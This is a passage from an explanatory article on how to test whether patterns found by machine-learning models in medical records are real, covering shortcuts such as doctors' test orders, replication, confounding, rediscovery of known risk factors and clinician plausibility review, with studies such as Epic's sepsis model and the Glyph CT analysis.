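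A doctor's suspicion can reach a model through the tests the doctor orders. For example, a doctor notices that a patient looks grey and is breathing fast, and orders a lactate test. The order goes into the record at once. In the training data, patients with such orders often turned out to have sepsis, so the model raises its estimate of the patient's risk before the laboratory has received the blood. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual checks for leakage will not catch this, because the order was already in the record when the model made its prediction.

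Part of the fall in the AUC occurs because the record contains less information of every kind early in a stay, so any model will predict worse. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar facts, with no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third cut-offs, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By that comparison, perhaps 0.09 of the 0.15 fall reflects the earlier time and the rest reflects the orders. This split is rough, as Yang and colleagues warn, because moving the cut-off also changes which patients and hours enter the calculation.

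### The updated model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it live through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Before patients met the sepsis criteria, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, which ran silently on the same patients. Before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new model's AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

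This improvement shows that a model can predict sepsis without waiting for these particular orders. But three features of the study leave open whether the new version relies on early signs of the disease itself.

Each of the four health systems had tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on, so the study tested each tuned version on later patients in the same system. It did not test an unchanged model in an unfamiliar hospital. To flag 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37.

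A patient also counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so anyone whose infection nobody suspected counted as not having sepsis. The outcome therefore depends partly on what doctors did, and a model can predict it well by predicting which patients they will come to worry about. Yang and colleagues propose an outcome that doesn't depend on the treating doctors. Reviewers would read each record as it stood at a given hour, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether the patient was already departing from the expected course.

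Finally, patients meet the criteria late by clinical standards. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the formal onset.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version in three hospitals around Boston, where it ran without showing its scores to anyone. That is a proper external validation, and the AUC was 0.86. But this figure gives each hospitalisation a single score. For a patient with sepsis it was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. When the researchers instead asked at every hour whether sepsis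 would follow within the next eight, the average AUC in the same patients was 0.62. It seems that the model is fairly good at telling which patients will develop sepsis and much worse at telling when, which is not what one would expect if it mainly detected the first stirrings of the disease. (In the four health systems that had tuned the model, scoring each prediction separately gave a better AUC, 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours.)

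### Why a shortcut can work in every hospital

Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 80% of patients with sepsis and for 10% of other patients. A model that used only whether the test was ordered, and not its result, would have an AUC of 0.85. It would have the same AUC in any hospital where doctors order the test at these rates, however common sepsis is. The AUC would fall to 0.5 in a hospital that tests everyone's lactate on arrival.

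Doctors in many hospitals have similar habits because they learn from the same guidelines. In the United States, national quality measures also push hospitals to treat sepsis early. External validation in ten such hospitals would test the same habit ten times. The first two of the four claims could therefore hold for the existence of a lactate order even if the third does not.

The effect reaches well beyond sepsis. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospitalisations at 973 US hospitals, using only administrative facts and the items that the hospital charged for on the first day. Such a list shows that a patient had two lactate tests, a chest X-ray and a dose of aspirin. It doesn't include a single test result, blood pressure or doctor's note. The researchers compared their models with published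 ones that used full medical records:

| Outcome | AUC, charges and administrative facts | AUC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The models without any measurements of the patient's body came within 0.04 to 0.06 of the others, even though they had only half an hour of charges for a patient admitted at 11:30 p.m.

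The comparison does not prove that the full-record models relied on doctors' behaviour. The two sets of models came from different hospitals, and charges for drugs and scans also reflect how ill the patient is. The study does provide a benchmark, since a model that predicts no better than a list of charges gives no reason to think it contains more than the staff already knew. For a candidate finding, the corresponding test is whether the pattern still predicts the outcome after researchers account for everything the staff ordered and did.

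Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a real example like the blood test at three in the morning. In a study of white blood cell counts, patients with a normal result from a test at an unusual hour were less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal result. The hour of the test predicted survival better than the count did.

Removing orders from the data is at best a partial remedy because, as Yang and colleagues note, a worried doctor also asks nurses to measure blood pressure more often. The frequency of a seemingly objective measurement therefore still reflects the doctor's suspicion. Moving the cut-off to before the first order, as Kamran and colleagues did, removes more of that influence, but nobody records when a doctor first becomes uneasy. The most informative hospital for testing the model is probably one with different routines, where staff order the same tests for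 everybody or can't order them at all.

### How much a replication can remove

An example with invented numbers shows how a second group of patients can help test a list of candidate findings. Suppose a model yields 1,000 candidates. Of these, 50 are real, meaning the pattern comes from the disease; 200 are confounded, meaning a third factor produces the association; and 750 are null, meaning there is no association beyond chance.

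Researchers test each candidate with a threshold of 5%, so that 5% of the null candidates pass by luck. The power of the test, its chance of detecting an association that exists, is 80%. The confounded candidates pass at the same 80% as the real ones, because their associations exist too. The researchers then repeat the test, with the same power and threshold, on new patients from a similar hospital:

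| Stage | Real | Confounded | Null | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 50 | 200 | 750 | 5% |
| After one test | 40 | 160 | 37.5 | 17% |
| After a replication | 32 | 128 | 1.9 | 20% |

The replication removes 95% of the remaining flukes, but the share of real findings rises only from 17% to 20%. Further replications of this kind can't raise it above 20%, because even with every fluke removed, only 50 of the 250 findings left would be real.

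Each test that a candidate passes multiplies the odds that it is real rather than null by 0.80/0.05 = 16, so two tests raise those odds from 1:15 to about 17:1. The odds that it is real rather than confounded stay at 1:4 however many tests it passes, because each one multiplies them by 0.80/0.80 = 1.

A replication helps more when the false candidates are mostly null rather than confounded. If only 20 of the 1,000 candidates were confounded and 930 were null, the share of passing candidates that are real would rise from 39% after the first test to 68% after the replication. Nobody knows the true proportions for patterns taken from medical records. But tests and treatments leave traces throughout a record, and sick people differ from healthy ones in many ways at once, so assuming few confounded candidates seems optimistic.

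The choice of new patients also affects how many of the surviving candidates are real. One replication in patients without most of the confounding separates real findings from confounded ones better than any number of replications in similar hospitals. Suppose the researchers in the first example replicate in such patients, and only 30% of the confounded candidates pass the second test. The candidates that pass are then 32 real, 48 confounded and 1.9 null, so 39% are real instead of 20%. For ascites and liver cancer, suitable patients would be people in whom a scan had ruled out cirrhosis. For the lactate order, they would be patients of a hospital that tests everyone.

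### Should exploratory studies be exempt?

Some researchers object that journals demand external validation of studies that were not meant to predict anything. In *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* (2026), Komatsu, a cardiologist in Osaka, distinguishes predictive machine learning, which aims at accuracy in new patients, from exploratory machine learning, which looks for structure in data to generate hypotheses. Komatsu argues that reviewers should judge exploratory work by whether its patterns are stable, reproducible and interpretable, and that otherwise they mistake it for failed prediction.

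The argument against requiring a large outside dataset is strongest where data are scarce. Doctors can't easily take tissue samples from the aorta or the brain, and in a newly described condition nobody knows yet what to measure. Doctors identified Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels in children, from a limited number of cases, when requiring such a dataset would have made little sense.

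Komatsu is right that the AUC is a poor measure of a hypothesis. The sign that triples the risk of an illness has an AUC of 0.52 in the specialist clinic, and a reviewer would be wrong to reject it for that reason. The question is whether the proposed criteria can replace testing on new patients.

Stability is the easiest to check. A common method is to draw many random samples from the same patients, repeat the analysis on each and see whether the pattern keeps appearing. In the invented population of 10,000 patients where cirrhosis causes both ascites and liver cancer, 95% of such samples would give a risk ratio for ascites between about 5 and 10. The association is stable, even though it is entirely due to cirrhosis. Komatsu also mentions cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back part of the data and test on it. Chekroud and colleagues tested their models this way within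 each trial. Three of the five passed, but the models beat chance in only 3 of 20 attempts in other trials.

Interpretability has the opposite weakness. Komatsu wants interpretations to be consistent with established biological knowledge. A lactate order would easily meet this criterion because lactate has an obvious connection with sepsis. I87, the scan pattern that Holland and colleagues could not fully characterise, would do badly on it.

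The exemption would also do most harm in the small studies that Komatsu hopes to encourage. In a small hospital, a test might have 20% power instead of 80%. Of the same 1,000 candidates, one such test would leave 10 real, 40 confounded and 37.5 null, so 43% of the remaining candidates would be flukes. Resampling would not remove many of them, because a coincidence among 200 patients tends to recur in samples drawn from those same 200. A replication at 80% power in a larger outside group would leave 8 real, 32 confounded and 1.9 null. Only about 5% would then be flukes, but about three in four would still be confounded.

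Komatsu agrees that researchers should go on to validate their hypotheses in independent datasets, and lists replication in other cohorts among the things that make an exploratory result more credible. The dispute is therefore about what a first paper must contain. A journal can reasonably publish a list of candidates from one hospital if the researchers call them hypotheses and state what result would refute each one. Researchers should not call any of them a finding until it has been confirmed in new patients. Kawasaki disease, for example, became an established diagnosis once doctors in other hospitals and countries recognised the same illness in children they treated.

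## Checking that a model recovers known risk factors

Replication removes flukes but not confounded patterns, so researchers often also check whether a model's patterns include known risk factors. A search of hospital records for signs of lung cancer should turn up smoking, and a search for signs of liver cancer should turn up cirrhosis. If it doesn't, something is probably wrong. The records may be mismatched, the follow-up too short, or the patients too few.

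Recovering known risk factors is less informative than failing to recover them. Success shows that the method can find true things in these data, but not how many of its other results are false. Suppose a dataset could reveal 50 known risk factors, and two methods each recover 45 of them, a rediscovery rate of 90%. The first also reports 100 unfamiliar patterns and the second reports 1,000, and in each case 60 are real. An unfamiliar pattern then has a 60% chance of being real if it came from the first method and a 6% chance if it came from the second. A program that reported every pattern in the data would recover all 50 known factors, but its output would not help distinguish real patterns from false ones.

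Known risk factors are also easier to find than unknown ones, because doctors tend to notice strong effects first. A method that recovers known factors may therefore lack the power to detect the weaker effects that remain. The medical literature also contains markers, such as yellow fingers, as well as causes, so a model can agree with it without having found a cause.

The check can also reject true findings. Researchers who discard every pattern that contradicts medical knowledge will remove many mistakes, but also any finding that would have corrected that knowledge.

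### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested machine learning on the records of pneumonia patients to estimate each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. The team still decided not to use them, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

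Another program in the project produced rules that people could read. One was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. The rule accurately described the data, because patients with a history of asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died.

A rule that predicts accurately could still be dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all asthmatic patients get intensive care and 5% of them die, that 20% of them would die if sent home, and that 11% of other patients die. Then p(death|asthma) is 5%, and a model is right to rank asthmatic patients below the others. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs p(death|asthma, do(send home)), which is 20%. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* gives the accurate version of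 the rule, which is that asthmatic patients have a lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

The pattern would have held up in external validation at any hospital that treated asthmatic patients the same way. It stood out because doctors expect asthma to make a lung infection more dangerous. The team could have corrected the neural network, for example by retraining it without the asthma variable. They rejected the network because it had probably picked up other such patterns that nobody could see. In slides for a 2017 talk, Caruana was still asking which "bad patterns" the readable rules had missed.

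Caruana and colleagues reanalysed 14,199 of the pneumonia patients with a newer kind of model, which adds up a separate curve for each of 46 facts about a patient and for a few pairs of facts. Anyone can plot and inspect these curves. The model had the best AUC of the five methods they compared, 0.857. In it, asthma lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with lung disease or chest pain, like those with asthma, may get earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody in the original project had recognised the patterns for lung disease and chest pain.

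Comparing a model with medical knowledge therefore reveals a pattern created by care only when the pattern clearly contradicts that knowledge. In the same model, patients had a lower risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. This is probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. That pattern also comes from doctors' behaviour, but it is unsurprising, so the comparison would not reveal it.

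The contradiction was a good reason not to send asthmatic patients home, but a weaker reason to believe that neither asthma nor anything that goes with it offers protection, because later studies have found similar patterns. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers people with severe sepsis in intensive care. After adjustment, those with stable asthma had a hazard ratio for death within 28 days of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.97) compared with those without asthma. Those with an acute asthma attack tended to do worse (1.82, interval 0.80 to 4.10). *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of Spanish covid-19 patients, reports an odds ratio for death with asthma of 0.78 overall and 0.73 among patients in hospital.

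Faster admission to intensive care can't fully explain the sepsis result, because everyone in the comparison was already in intensive care. Doctors may admit asthmatic patients when they are less ill, which would make asthma look protective among inpatients, just as a broken leg appeared to protect against pneumonia in the invented town. The steroids many asthmatic patients inhale may also help. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019*, which found fewer hospital deaths among women who had asthma as well as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, mentions both selection and steroid use. If steroids are even part of the reason, a rule that rejects any finding that contradicts medical knowledge would have discarded a clue to treatment.

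### How Glyph gets from scans to associations

Rediscovery plays a large part in the case that Holland and colleagues make for Glyph. They argue that its recovery of known disease relationships supports using it to explore new hypotheses. They built it on 20,391 abdominal CT scans of 14,652 patients at Stanford's main hospital, together with the radiologists' reports and the patients' blood tests. The pipeline works as follows:

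1. Three foundation models turn each patient's data into lists of numbers called embeddings. A scan becomes 2,048 numbers, a radiologist's report 4,096 and a history of blood tests 768. A single number usually mixes several unrelated facts, so nobody can read it directly.
2. A sparse autoencoder splits each embedding into features. It has 8,192 slots but may use only 40 of them for any one embedding, and training adjusts it until those 40 are enough to rebuild the embedding as closely as possible. Because few features are active at once, each tends to pick out a recognisable group of patients, such as those with ascites. The reports yielded 3,315 features, the scans 343 and the blood tests 627, which makes 4,285.
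3. The researchers grouped diagnosis codes into diseases and chose 141 that the embeddings predicted especially well. For each disease, a scan counts as a case if the first diagnosis came one to four years later. It counts as a control if the patient had at least four years of follow-up without the diagnosis. The analysis leaves out all other scans.
4. Each feature paired with each outcome gives 4,285 × 141 = 604,185 tests. A logistic regression for each pair estimates the odds ratio for a rise of one standard deviation in the feature. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 30,000 pairs would look significant by chance. The researchers therefore divided 0.05 by the number of tests, which is called a Bonferroni correction, and required a p-value below 8.28 × 10⁻⁸ as well as an odds ratio above 1. This left 4,463 associations, involving 397 features.
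5. A language model describes each of the 397 features by comparing 20 patients in whom it is strongly active with 20 in whom it is not. It then has to use its description to sort 40 new patients. Its descriptions reached 75% accuracy for 88.6% of the report features but only 52.5% of the scan features.

The last step matters for rediscovery because a feature needs a name before anyone can match it with a known risk factor. Models don't necessarily group illnesses the way doctors do. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* applies the same tool to a model trained on hospital records and reports that the model's categories differ from those of the standard classification of diseases.

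The fourth step requires an odds ratio above 1. This discards every feature linked to lower risk, so the asthma rule could not have appeared among the 4,463 associations.

The strict threshold should exclude nearly all flukes if the assumptions behind the p-values hold, but one of them is doubtful. The analysis treats every scan as a separate observation, although some patients had several, and two scans of one person provide less information than scans of two people. The true p-values are therefore probably somewhat larger than the calculated ones.

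### Replication at three sites

Holland and colleagues then applied the same features, unchanged, to three groups of patients who had played no part in the search:

| Patients | Number | Associations tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Stanford hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 3,095 (69.3%) |
| A community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 3,314 (74.3%) |
| Four Mayo Clinic hospitals | 6,085 | 3,109 | 1,701 (54.7%) |

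The Mayo Clinic test covers only scans and reports, because few of its patients had blood results on record. An association counts as replicated if its odds ratio is again above 1 and it passes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit false positives to about 5% of accepted results. The effect size does not have to match.

Failing this test does not always count against a feature. One feature from the reports, which marks metastatic cancer, had 32 associations with later illness. Of these, 25 replicated at the same hospital, 26 at the community hospital and none at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues attribute the Mayo Clinic result to different coding practices, which seems right, since metastatic cancer is just as dangerous for patients there.

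A model can pass this check on the basis of very few cases. A report feature for cirrhosis and varices (swollen veins caused by liver disease) predicted primary liver cancer in all four groups, with odds ratios of 2.45 at the discovery site, 2.55 at the same hospital, 1.73 at the community hospital and 1.64 at the Mayo Clinic. But according to the study's list of outcomes, liver cancer followed only 4 of the scans in the same-hospital group and 6 at the community hospital. The p-value for those 4 cases, 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, comes from an approximation that needs many more. This does no harm here because cirrhosis is already known to lead to liver cancer, but the same evidence would be weak support for an unfamiliar pattern.

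### Adjusting for confounders

To see which associations might be due to confounding, the researchers adjusted each one for age, sex, race, body-mass index, alcohol and smoking, and for up to ten other features that were strongly associated with the same outcome. They used a method called double machine learning, based on the model

log odds of the outcome = θT + r(W)

where T is how active the feature is in a patient, W stands for the confounders, r(W) is the patient's baseline risk given those confounders, and θ is the feature's own contribution. A program estimates two things from the confounders, the baseline risk and how active the feature should be in a patient like this one. Subtracting the expected activity from the actual activity leaves the part of the feature that the confounders can't explain. The method then finds the θ at which this leftover part is no longer related to the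 errors in the predicted outcome. To limit overfitting, the two estimates for each scan come from models fitted without that scan. For ascites and cirrhosis, the question becomes whether patients with more ascites than their cirrhosis would suggest also develop more cancer than expected.

After adjustment, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) were still significant with an odds ratio above 1, as were 643 of 3,109 (20.7%) at the Mayo Clinic.

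Many of the lost associations are ones that doctors would expect to disappear. Features for low albumin, a blood protein that falls in many serious illnesses, kept at most 17% of their associations. The feature for cirrhosis and varices kept its link with liver cancer in all four groups. But a feature for calcium in the coronary arteries and heart valves, an established warning sign of heart disease, lost 32 of its 38 associations. It may still be a good marker but add little to other features for the same diseased arteries.

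Holland and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of overadjustment by not adjusting for any feature whose correlation with the tested one was 0.35 or more, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. But a strong confounder is usually strongly correlated with the pattern it produces, so this rule can exclude it from the adjustment. Cirrhosis both enlarges the spleen and leads to liver cancer. The feature for an enlarged spleen had a correlation of 0.46 with liver disease, so they did not adjust for liver disease, and an enlarged spleen remained associated with liver cancer in all four groups. The association weakened when a separate analysis included cirrhosis. In the invented patients used earlier to explain ascites, the correlation between ascites and cirrhosis is 0.57, so the rule would have excluded cirrhosis from the adjustment and left the ratio misleading.

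The researchers acknowledge that their results were sensitive to the threshold, and recommend choosing confounders from knowledge of the disease instead. The 26.8% therefore does not estimate how many associations are real. Some of the associations that remained are still due to an unadjusted confounder, and some that disappeared belong to useful markers.

### What Glyph recovered and what it missed

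The rediscovered risk factors involve several organs. A blood-test feature for azotaemia, a build-up of nitrogen waste, predicted chronic kidney failure, dialysis (odds ratios of 2.04 to 3.21 across the groups) and kidney transplants (2.53 to 2.87). Eight of its 11 kidney associations remained after adjustment. Calcium in the coronary arteries and valves predicted heart attacks, with odds ratios of 1.25 to 1.70.

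Some of this agreement is expected because Merlin, the foundation model that Glyph uses for scans, was trained on scans paired with radiologists' reports and diagnosis codes, so its embeddings contain much of what radiologists already describe. For dementia, the scans did add information beyond the reports. Five scan features for hardened or calcified arteries, taken together, still predicted dementia after adjustment (odds ratio 1.41), while seven similar features from the reports did not (0.93).

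The known risk factors that the model missed are more instructive than the ones it recovered. Genetic studies and trials have established that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, yet none of the four blood-test features that captured abnormal cholesterol emerged as a major cardiovascular risk marker. Inflammation also plays a part in heart disease, but most of the inflammation features had no substantial association with the disease. Protein in the urine, one of the two measures that doctors use to stage chronic kidney disease, had no feature of its own.

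Holland and colleagues suggest that widespread use of statins may explain the result for cholesterol. Doctors prescribe statins to people at high risk, but the drugs remove only part of that risk. Suppose 1,000 patients have low cholesterol because they take statins, and their risk of a heart attack is 7%. Another 1,000 have naturally low cholesterol and a risk of 5%. The average risk among patients with low cholesterol is then 6%. If untreated patients with higher cholesterol also have a risk of 6%, cholesterol does not predict heart attacks, even though it causes them. Comparing only patients who had never taken statins would test this explanation.

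Treatment, which also distorted the pneumonia data by making a danger look protective, would make a cause look harmless here. A search of medical records is likely to miss other causes that doctors already treat well, so failing to find a risk factor is poor evidence that the factor doesn't matter.

The choice of patients also affects what such a search finds. Everyone in the study had received an abdominal CT scan, so abdominal illness was probably more common among them than in the general population. Holland and colleagues think this may be partly why liver abnormalities were among the strongest adjusted markers even for cardiovascular outcomes.

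### Ten features against the published markers

A list of known risk factors drawn up independently of the search would allow researchers to count hits and misses. The nearest thing in the Glyph study is a comparison with the medical literature. An AI agent screened 342,647 papers for scan findings, blood tests and clinical risk factors that predict any of 21 outcomes. From these papers, the researchers reconstructed 411 published markers in their own data, about 20 per outcome. They then took the ten best Glyph features and the ten best published markers for each outcome, ranked at the discovery site, and tested both in the pooled patients of the same hospital and the community hospital:

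| Markers | Replicated | Median adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten Glyph features per outcome | 64.8% | 1.31 |
| Diagnosis codes matched to those features | 54.8% | 1.19 |
| Top ten published markers per outcome | 41.2% | 1.16 |
| All published markers | 28.2% | 1.10 |

The comparison favours Glyph in one respect. Its ten features were chosen from hundreds of candidates, while the ten published markers were chosen from about 20. The best ten of a large pool will usually be stronger than the best ten of a small one, even if the average candidate is no better. The researchers also had to approximate some of the published markers from the data they had.

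Fewer than half of even the best published markers replicated, although the agent considered only papers that had appeared in a leading journal or had at least 50 citations. Some of these markers may be wrong, but rare outcomes, approximate measurements and an unusual group of patients probably explain many of the failures. A candidate finding that fails to replicate in these data may therefore still be true.

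Holland and colleagues also tested whether Glyph adds to what is known, the second of the four claims. A model with only the published markers had an average AUC of 0.749 on the held-out patients, and adding ten Glyph features per outcome raised it to 0.774. For sepsis, the AUC rose from 0.673 to 0.706. It did not improve for dementia (0.871 before and 0.870 after), and the change for Alzheimer's disease, from 0.840 to 0.842, was not significant.

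Besides sepsis, the largest gain they describe in detail was for a form of heart failure in which the heart pumps with normal force but doesn't fill properly. The AUC rose from 0.824 to 0.854, and the added features included azotaemia, an enlarged spleen and the diagnosis code I87, none of which was among the published markers for that outcome. This is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems, because a feature can be missing from a list of about 20 markers and still be familiar to cardiologists. For example, the researchers cite published work that links kidney disease with later heart disease.

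The researchers also ran the same search on diagnosis codes from each patient's whole medical history. This produced 15,274 associations, 3.4 times as many as Glyph, but a smaller share of them replicated (49.1% at the same hospital and 63.9% at the community hospital). However, the researchers had selected the 141 outcomes in this test because the embeddings predicted them well, which gives Glyph an advantage.

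### Two patterns that the reports left out

We can't check I87, the unexplained pattern around the liver and bile ducts, against known risk factors because there is none to compare it with. But its associations with later illness replicate unusually well. Of the 96 associations, 91 held at the same hospital, 93 at the community hospital and 73 at the Mayo Clinic.

Holland and colleagues covered small cubes of 15 scans, one after another, and recorded how much the feature's activity fell. The falls were concentrated in the liver, the spleen, the veins that drain into the liver, and the first part of the small intestine. They also compared patients with and without the pattern within narrower groups. I87 was most strongly correlated with previous gallbladder removal, but it still predicted heart attacks in several groups separated by gallbladder surgery, cirrhosis and other liver conditions.

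After adjustment, I87 was still associated with at least one outcome in every disease group, including the one for bones, joints and injuries. This breadth is a reason for caution, because it fits a sign of general frailty much better than a sign of one disease.

The choice of controls may add to the effect. For example, a sign might have nothing to do with a disease but make people more likely to die of other causes. Of 1,000 patients with the sign and 1,000 without it, 50 in each group get the diagnosis within one to four years. Among the other 950 in each group, half of those with the sign and a tenth of those without it die before the four years are over. The analysis drops these patients because they lack four years of follow-up, leaving 475 controls with the sign and 855 without. The odds ratio is then (50/475) ÷ (50/855) = 1.8, although the sign has no effect on the disease.

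For I87, a survival analysis that includes patients until they die also showed more illness as the feature became more active, so dropped patients are unlikely to fully explain the association. But the study has no negative control, such as an outcome that the pattern could not plausibly affect, to show how large an odds ratio this design produces when there is no real effect.

The outcomes are also uncertain because they come from diagnosis codes. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some associations may reflect illness that was already present but undocumented. I87 could then be an early sign of existing liver disease, much as weight loss can be an early sign of a tumour. The researchers suggest that clinicians could check diagnoses and dates against the full records, and that stronger validation would need studies that follow patients forward in time using fixed diagnostic criteria.

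The language model also could not describe another scan feature, I76, from the radiologists' reports. This feature predicted later pneumonia, sepsis and blood poisoning. Radiologists then looked at the scans in which it was most active and saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. Earlier research had found that a blocked bowel lets bacteria pass through the gut wall, but researchers could compare I76 with that finding only after someone had recognised what the feature showed.

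## Asking clinicians whether a pattern makes sense

The radiologists who looked at I76 and saw distended bowel were doing the simplest kind of clinician review, which is to examine the scans behind a pattern and name it. Researchers often ask clinicians to do more, such as rate how plausible each pattern is, propose a mechanism that links it to the disease, or judge whether an explanation of a model's output, such as a ranking of the variables that influenced it, makes sense. Clinician review helps remove errors from a list of candidate findings, but it is much weaker evidence that the remaining candidates are true.

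### What clinicians catch

Clinicians know how medical records are made, so they can spot errors that a statistician might miss. In an older version of the International Classification of Diseases, for example, code V58 covers aftercare and unspecified procedures, so a pattern that predicts V58 may predict follow-up appointments rather than an illness. If a record lists both prostate cancer and a pregnancy, someone has probably merged two patients' files.

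Clinicians also notice when an effect runs in the wrong direction. If a blood thinner seems to prevent bleeding, it is probably because doctors avoid giving it to patients who bleed easily. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project stood out in the same way. Specialists also know the artefacts of their own field. A dermatologist will recognise surgical ink around a mole that a programmer might take for part of the lesion.

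These checks only work on patterns that look wrong, so the link between lactate orders and sepsis would pass them.

### Plausible to whom, and when

Doctors have long used plausibility to help judge whether an association is causal. Hill, a medical statistician who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, included it among nine things to consider in his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*. The others included the strength of the association, its consistency across studies and whether the supposed cause comes first. Hill found plausibility helpful but thought researchers could not demand it, because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. As one example, he cited a nineteenth-century essay on the misuse of statistics, whose author thought it ridiculous for a traveller who caught typhus on an emigrant ship to blame vermin carried by the sick passengers.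 Scientists later found that body lice spread typhus.

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and accept a false pattern because it comes with a good explanation. In an experiment published in 1980 by the psychologists Anderson, Lepper and Ross, participants read two invented case histories about firefighters. The cases suggested to some participants that risk-takers make better firefighters, and to others that they make worse ones. Some participants then wrote an explanation of the relationship. Even after learning that the cases were made up, participants tended to keep believing in the relationship. The results suggested that thinking of an explanation was part of the reason. The participants were not doctors judging medical data, but asking clinicians to propose a mechanism may likewise make them more confident in a pattern without giving them new evidence for it.

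### Star signs and hospital admissions

Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006), in *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, used star signs to show how easily a large search finds meaningless associations. They randomly split the records of all 10,674,945 adults in Ontario, Canada, into two halves. In the first half, they went through the reasons for urgent hospital admission, starting with the most common. For each one, they found the star sign with the highest admission rate and tested it against the other eleven signs combined. They stopped when every sign had two diagnoses with a significantly higher rate, which took 223 diagnoses.

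For 72 of the 223 diagnoses, the star sign with the highest rate had a significantly higher rate than the others. Picking the highest of twelve signs makes this more likely to happen by chance. If star signs have no effect, each sign has about a 2.5% chance of a significantly high rate, so the chance that at least one of the twelve has one is roughly 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%. That would give about 58 of the 223 diagnoses, not far below 72.

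They then tested 24 of the associations, two for each sign, in the other half of the population. Two were significant again. People born under Leo were 15% more likely to be in hospital with bleeding in the gut, and Sagittarians were 38% more likely to be in hospital with a broken upper arm. With 24 tests at the usual threshold, there is a 71% chance that at least one will be significant by chance. Neither result was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

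The plausibility check works well here, because any doctor would reject both associations that passed the second test. But doctors would reject them because of the words "Leo" and "Sagittarius", not because of the numbers. Austin and colleagues point out that if they had grouped people by clinical or demographic features instead, someone could probably have found a plausible explanation for many of the associations.

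Pisces had a 13% higher rate of heart failure and a 10% higher rate of acute heart disease caused by a poor blood supply, but neither result held up in the second half of the population. If the groups had been users of twelve blood-pressure drugs, a cardiologist could easily have suggested how a drug might strain the heart, and the two results would have seemed to support each other. The Sagittarians' broken arms would have been just as easy to explain, since a drug that lowers blood pressure too far makes people dizzy and more likely to fall.

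Austin and colleagues also describe a trial of the drug amlodipine for heart failure. Patients with a severe form not caused by blocked coronary arteries were less likely to die if they took the drug (p < 0.001). The investigators had planned to look at this group, and the result seemed promising enough to justify a second trial in such patients. The second trial found no effect on deaths or cardiac events.

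### Hypotheses from invented letters

Language models can now produce medical hypotheses, with reasons, much faster than clinicians can review them. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, May, Greß and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of doctors' letters about fictional patients with advanced lung cancer and asked it for one new, clinically relevant hypothesis at a time. Two other language models had written the letters from 14 facts about each patient, such as mutations, treatments and survival.

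One hypothesis concerned patients who had a mutation in the KRAS gene and received immunotherapy. It proposed that those who had also lost the function of another gene, STK11, were more likely to develop severe inflammation of the bowel. An oncologist rated each hypothesis on three things: whether the letters supported the model's justification, whether the association made biological sense, and whether it was new. The model produced five hypotheses from 80 letters and five from 160:

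| Letters | Justification fully correct | Plausibility rated high | Novelty rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 160 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

When the model had more letters to read, its justifications got much worse, but the plausibility ratings rose slightly. Both hypotheses with an incorrect justification received the highest plausibility rating. This makes sense because an oncologist can judge whether an association is biologically reasonable without checking whether it occurs in the data. In both sets, the hypothesis rated most novel was also rated least plausible, so a team that kept only the most plausible hypotheses would have discarded the most novel ones.

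Ten hypotheses and one oncologist are too few to measure how strong this effect is, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true. Even a fully correct justification means only that the pattern is present in letters about invented patients. People were more useful for clarifying errors in the letters. In another part of the study, the researchers planted contradictions and gaps in 40 letters. Having the model flag possible errors and a person clarify them resolved almost all of the planted problems.

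### Asking what changed in the picture

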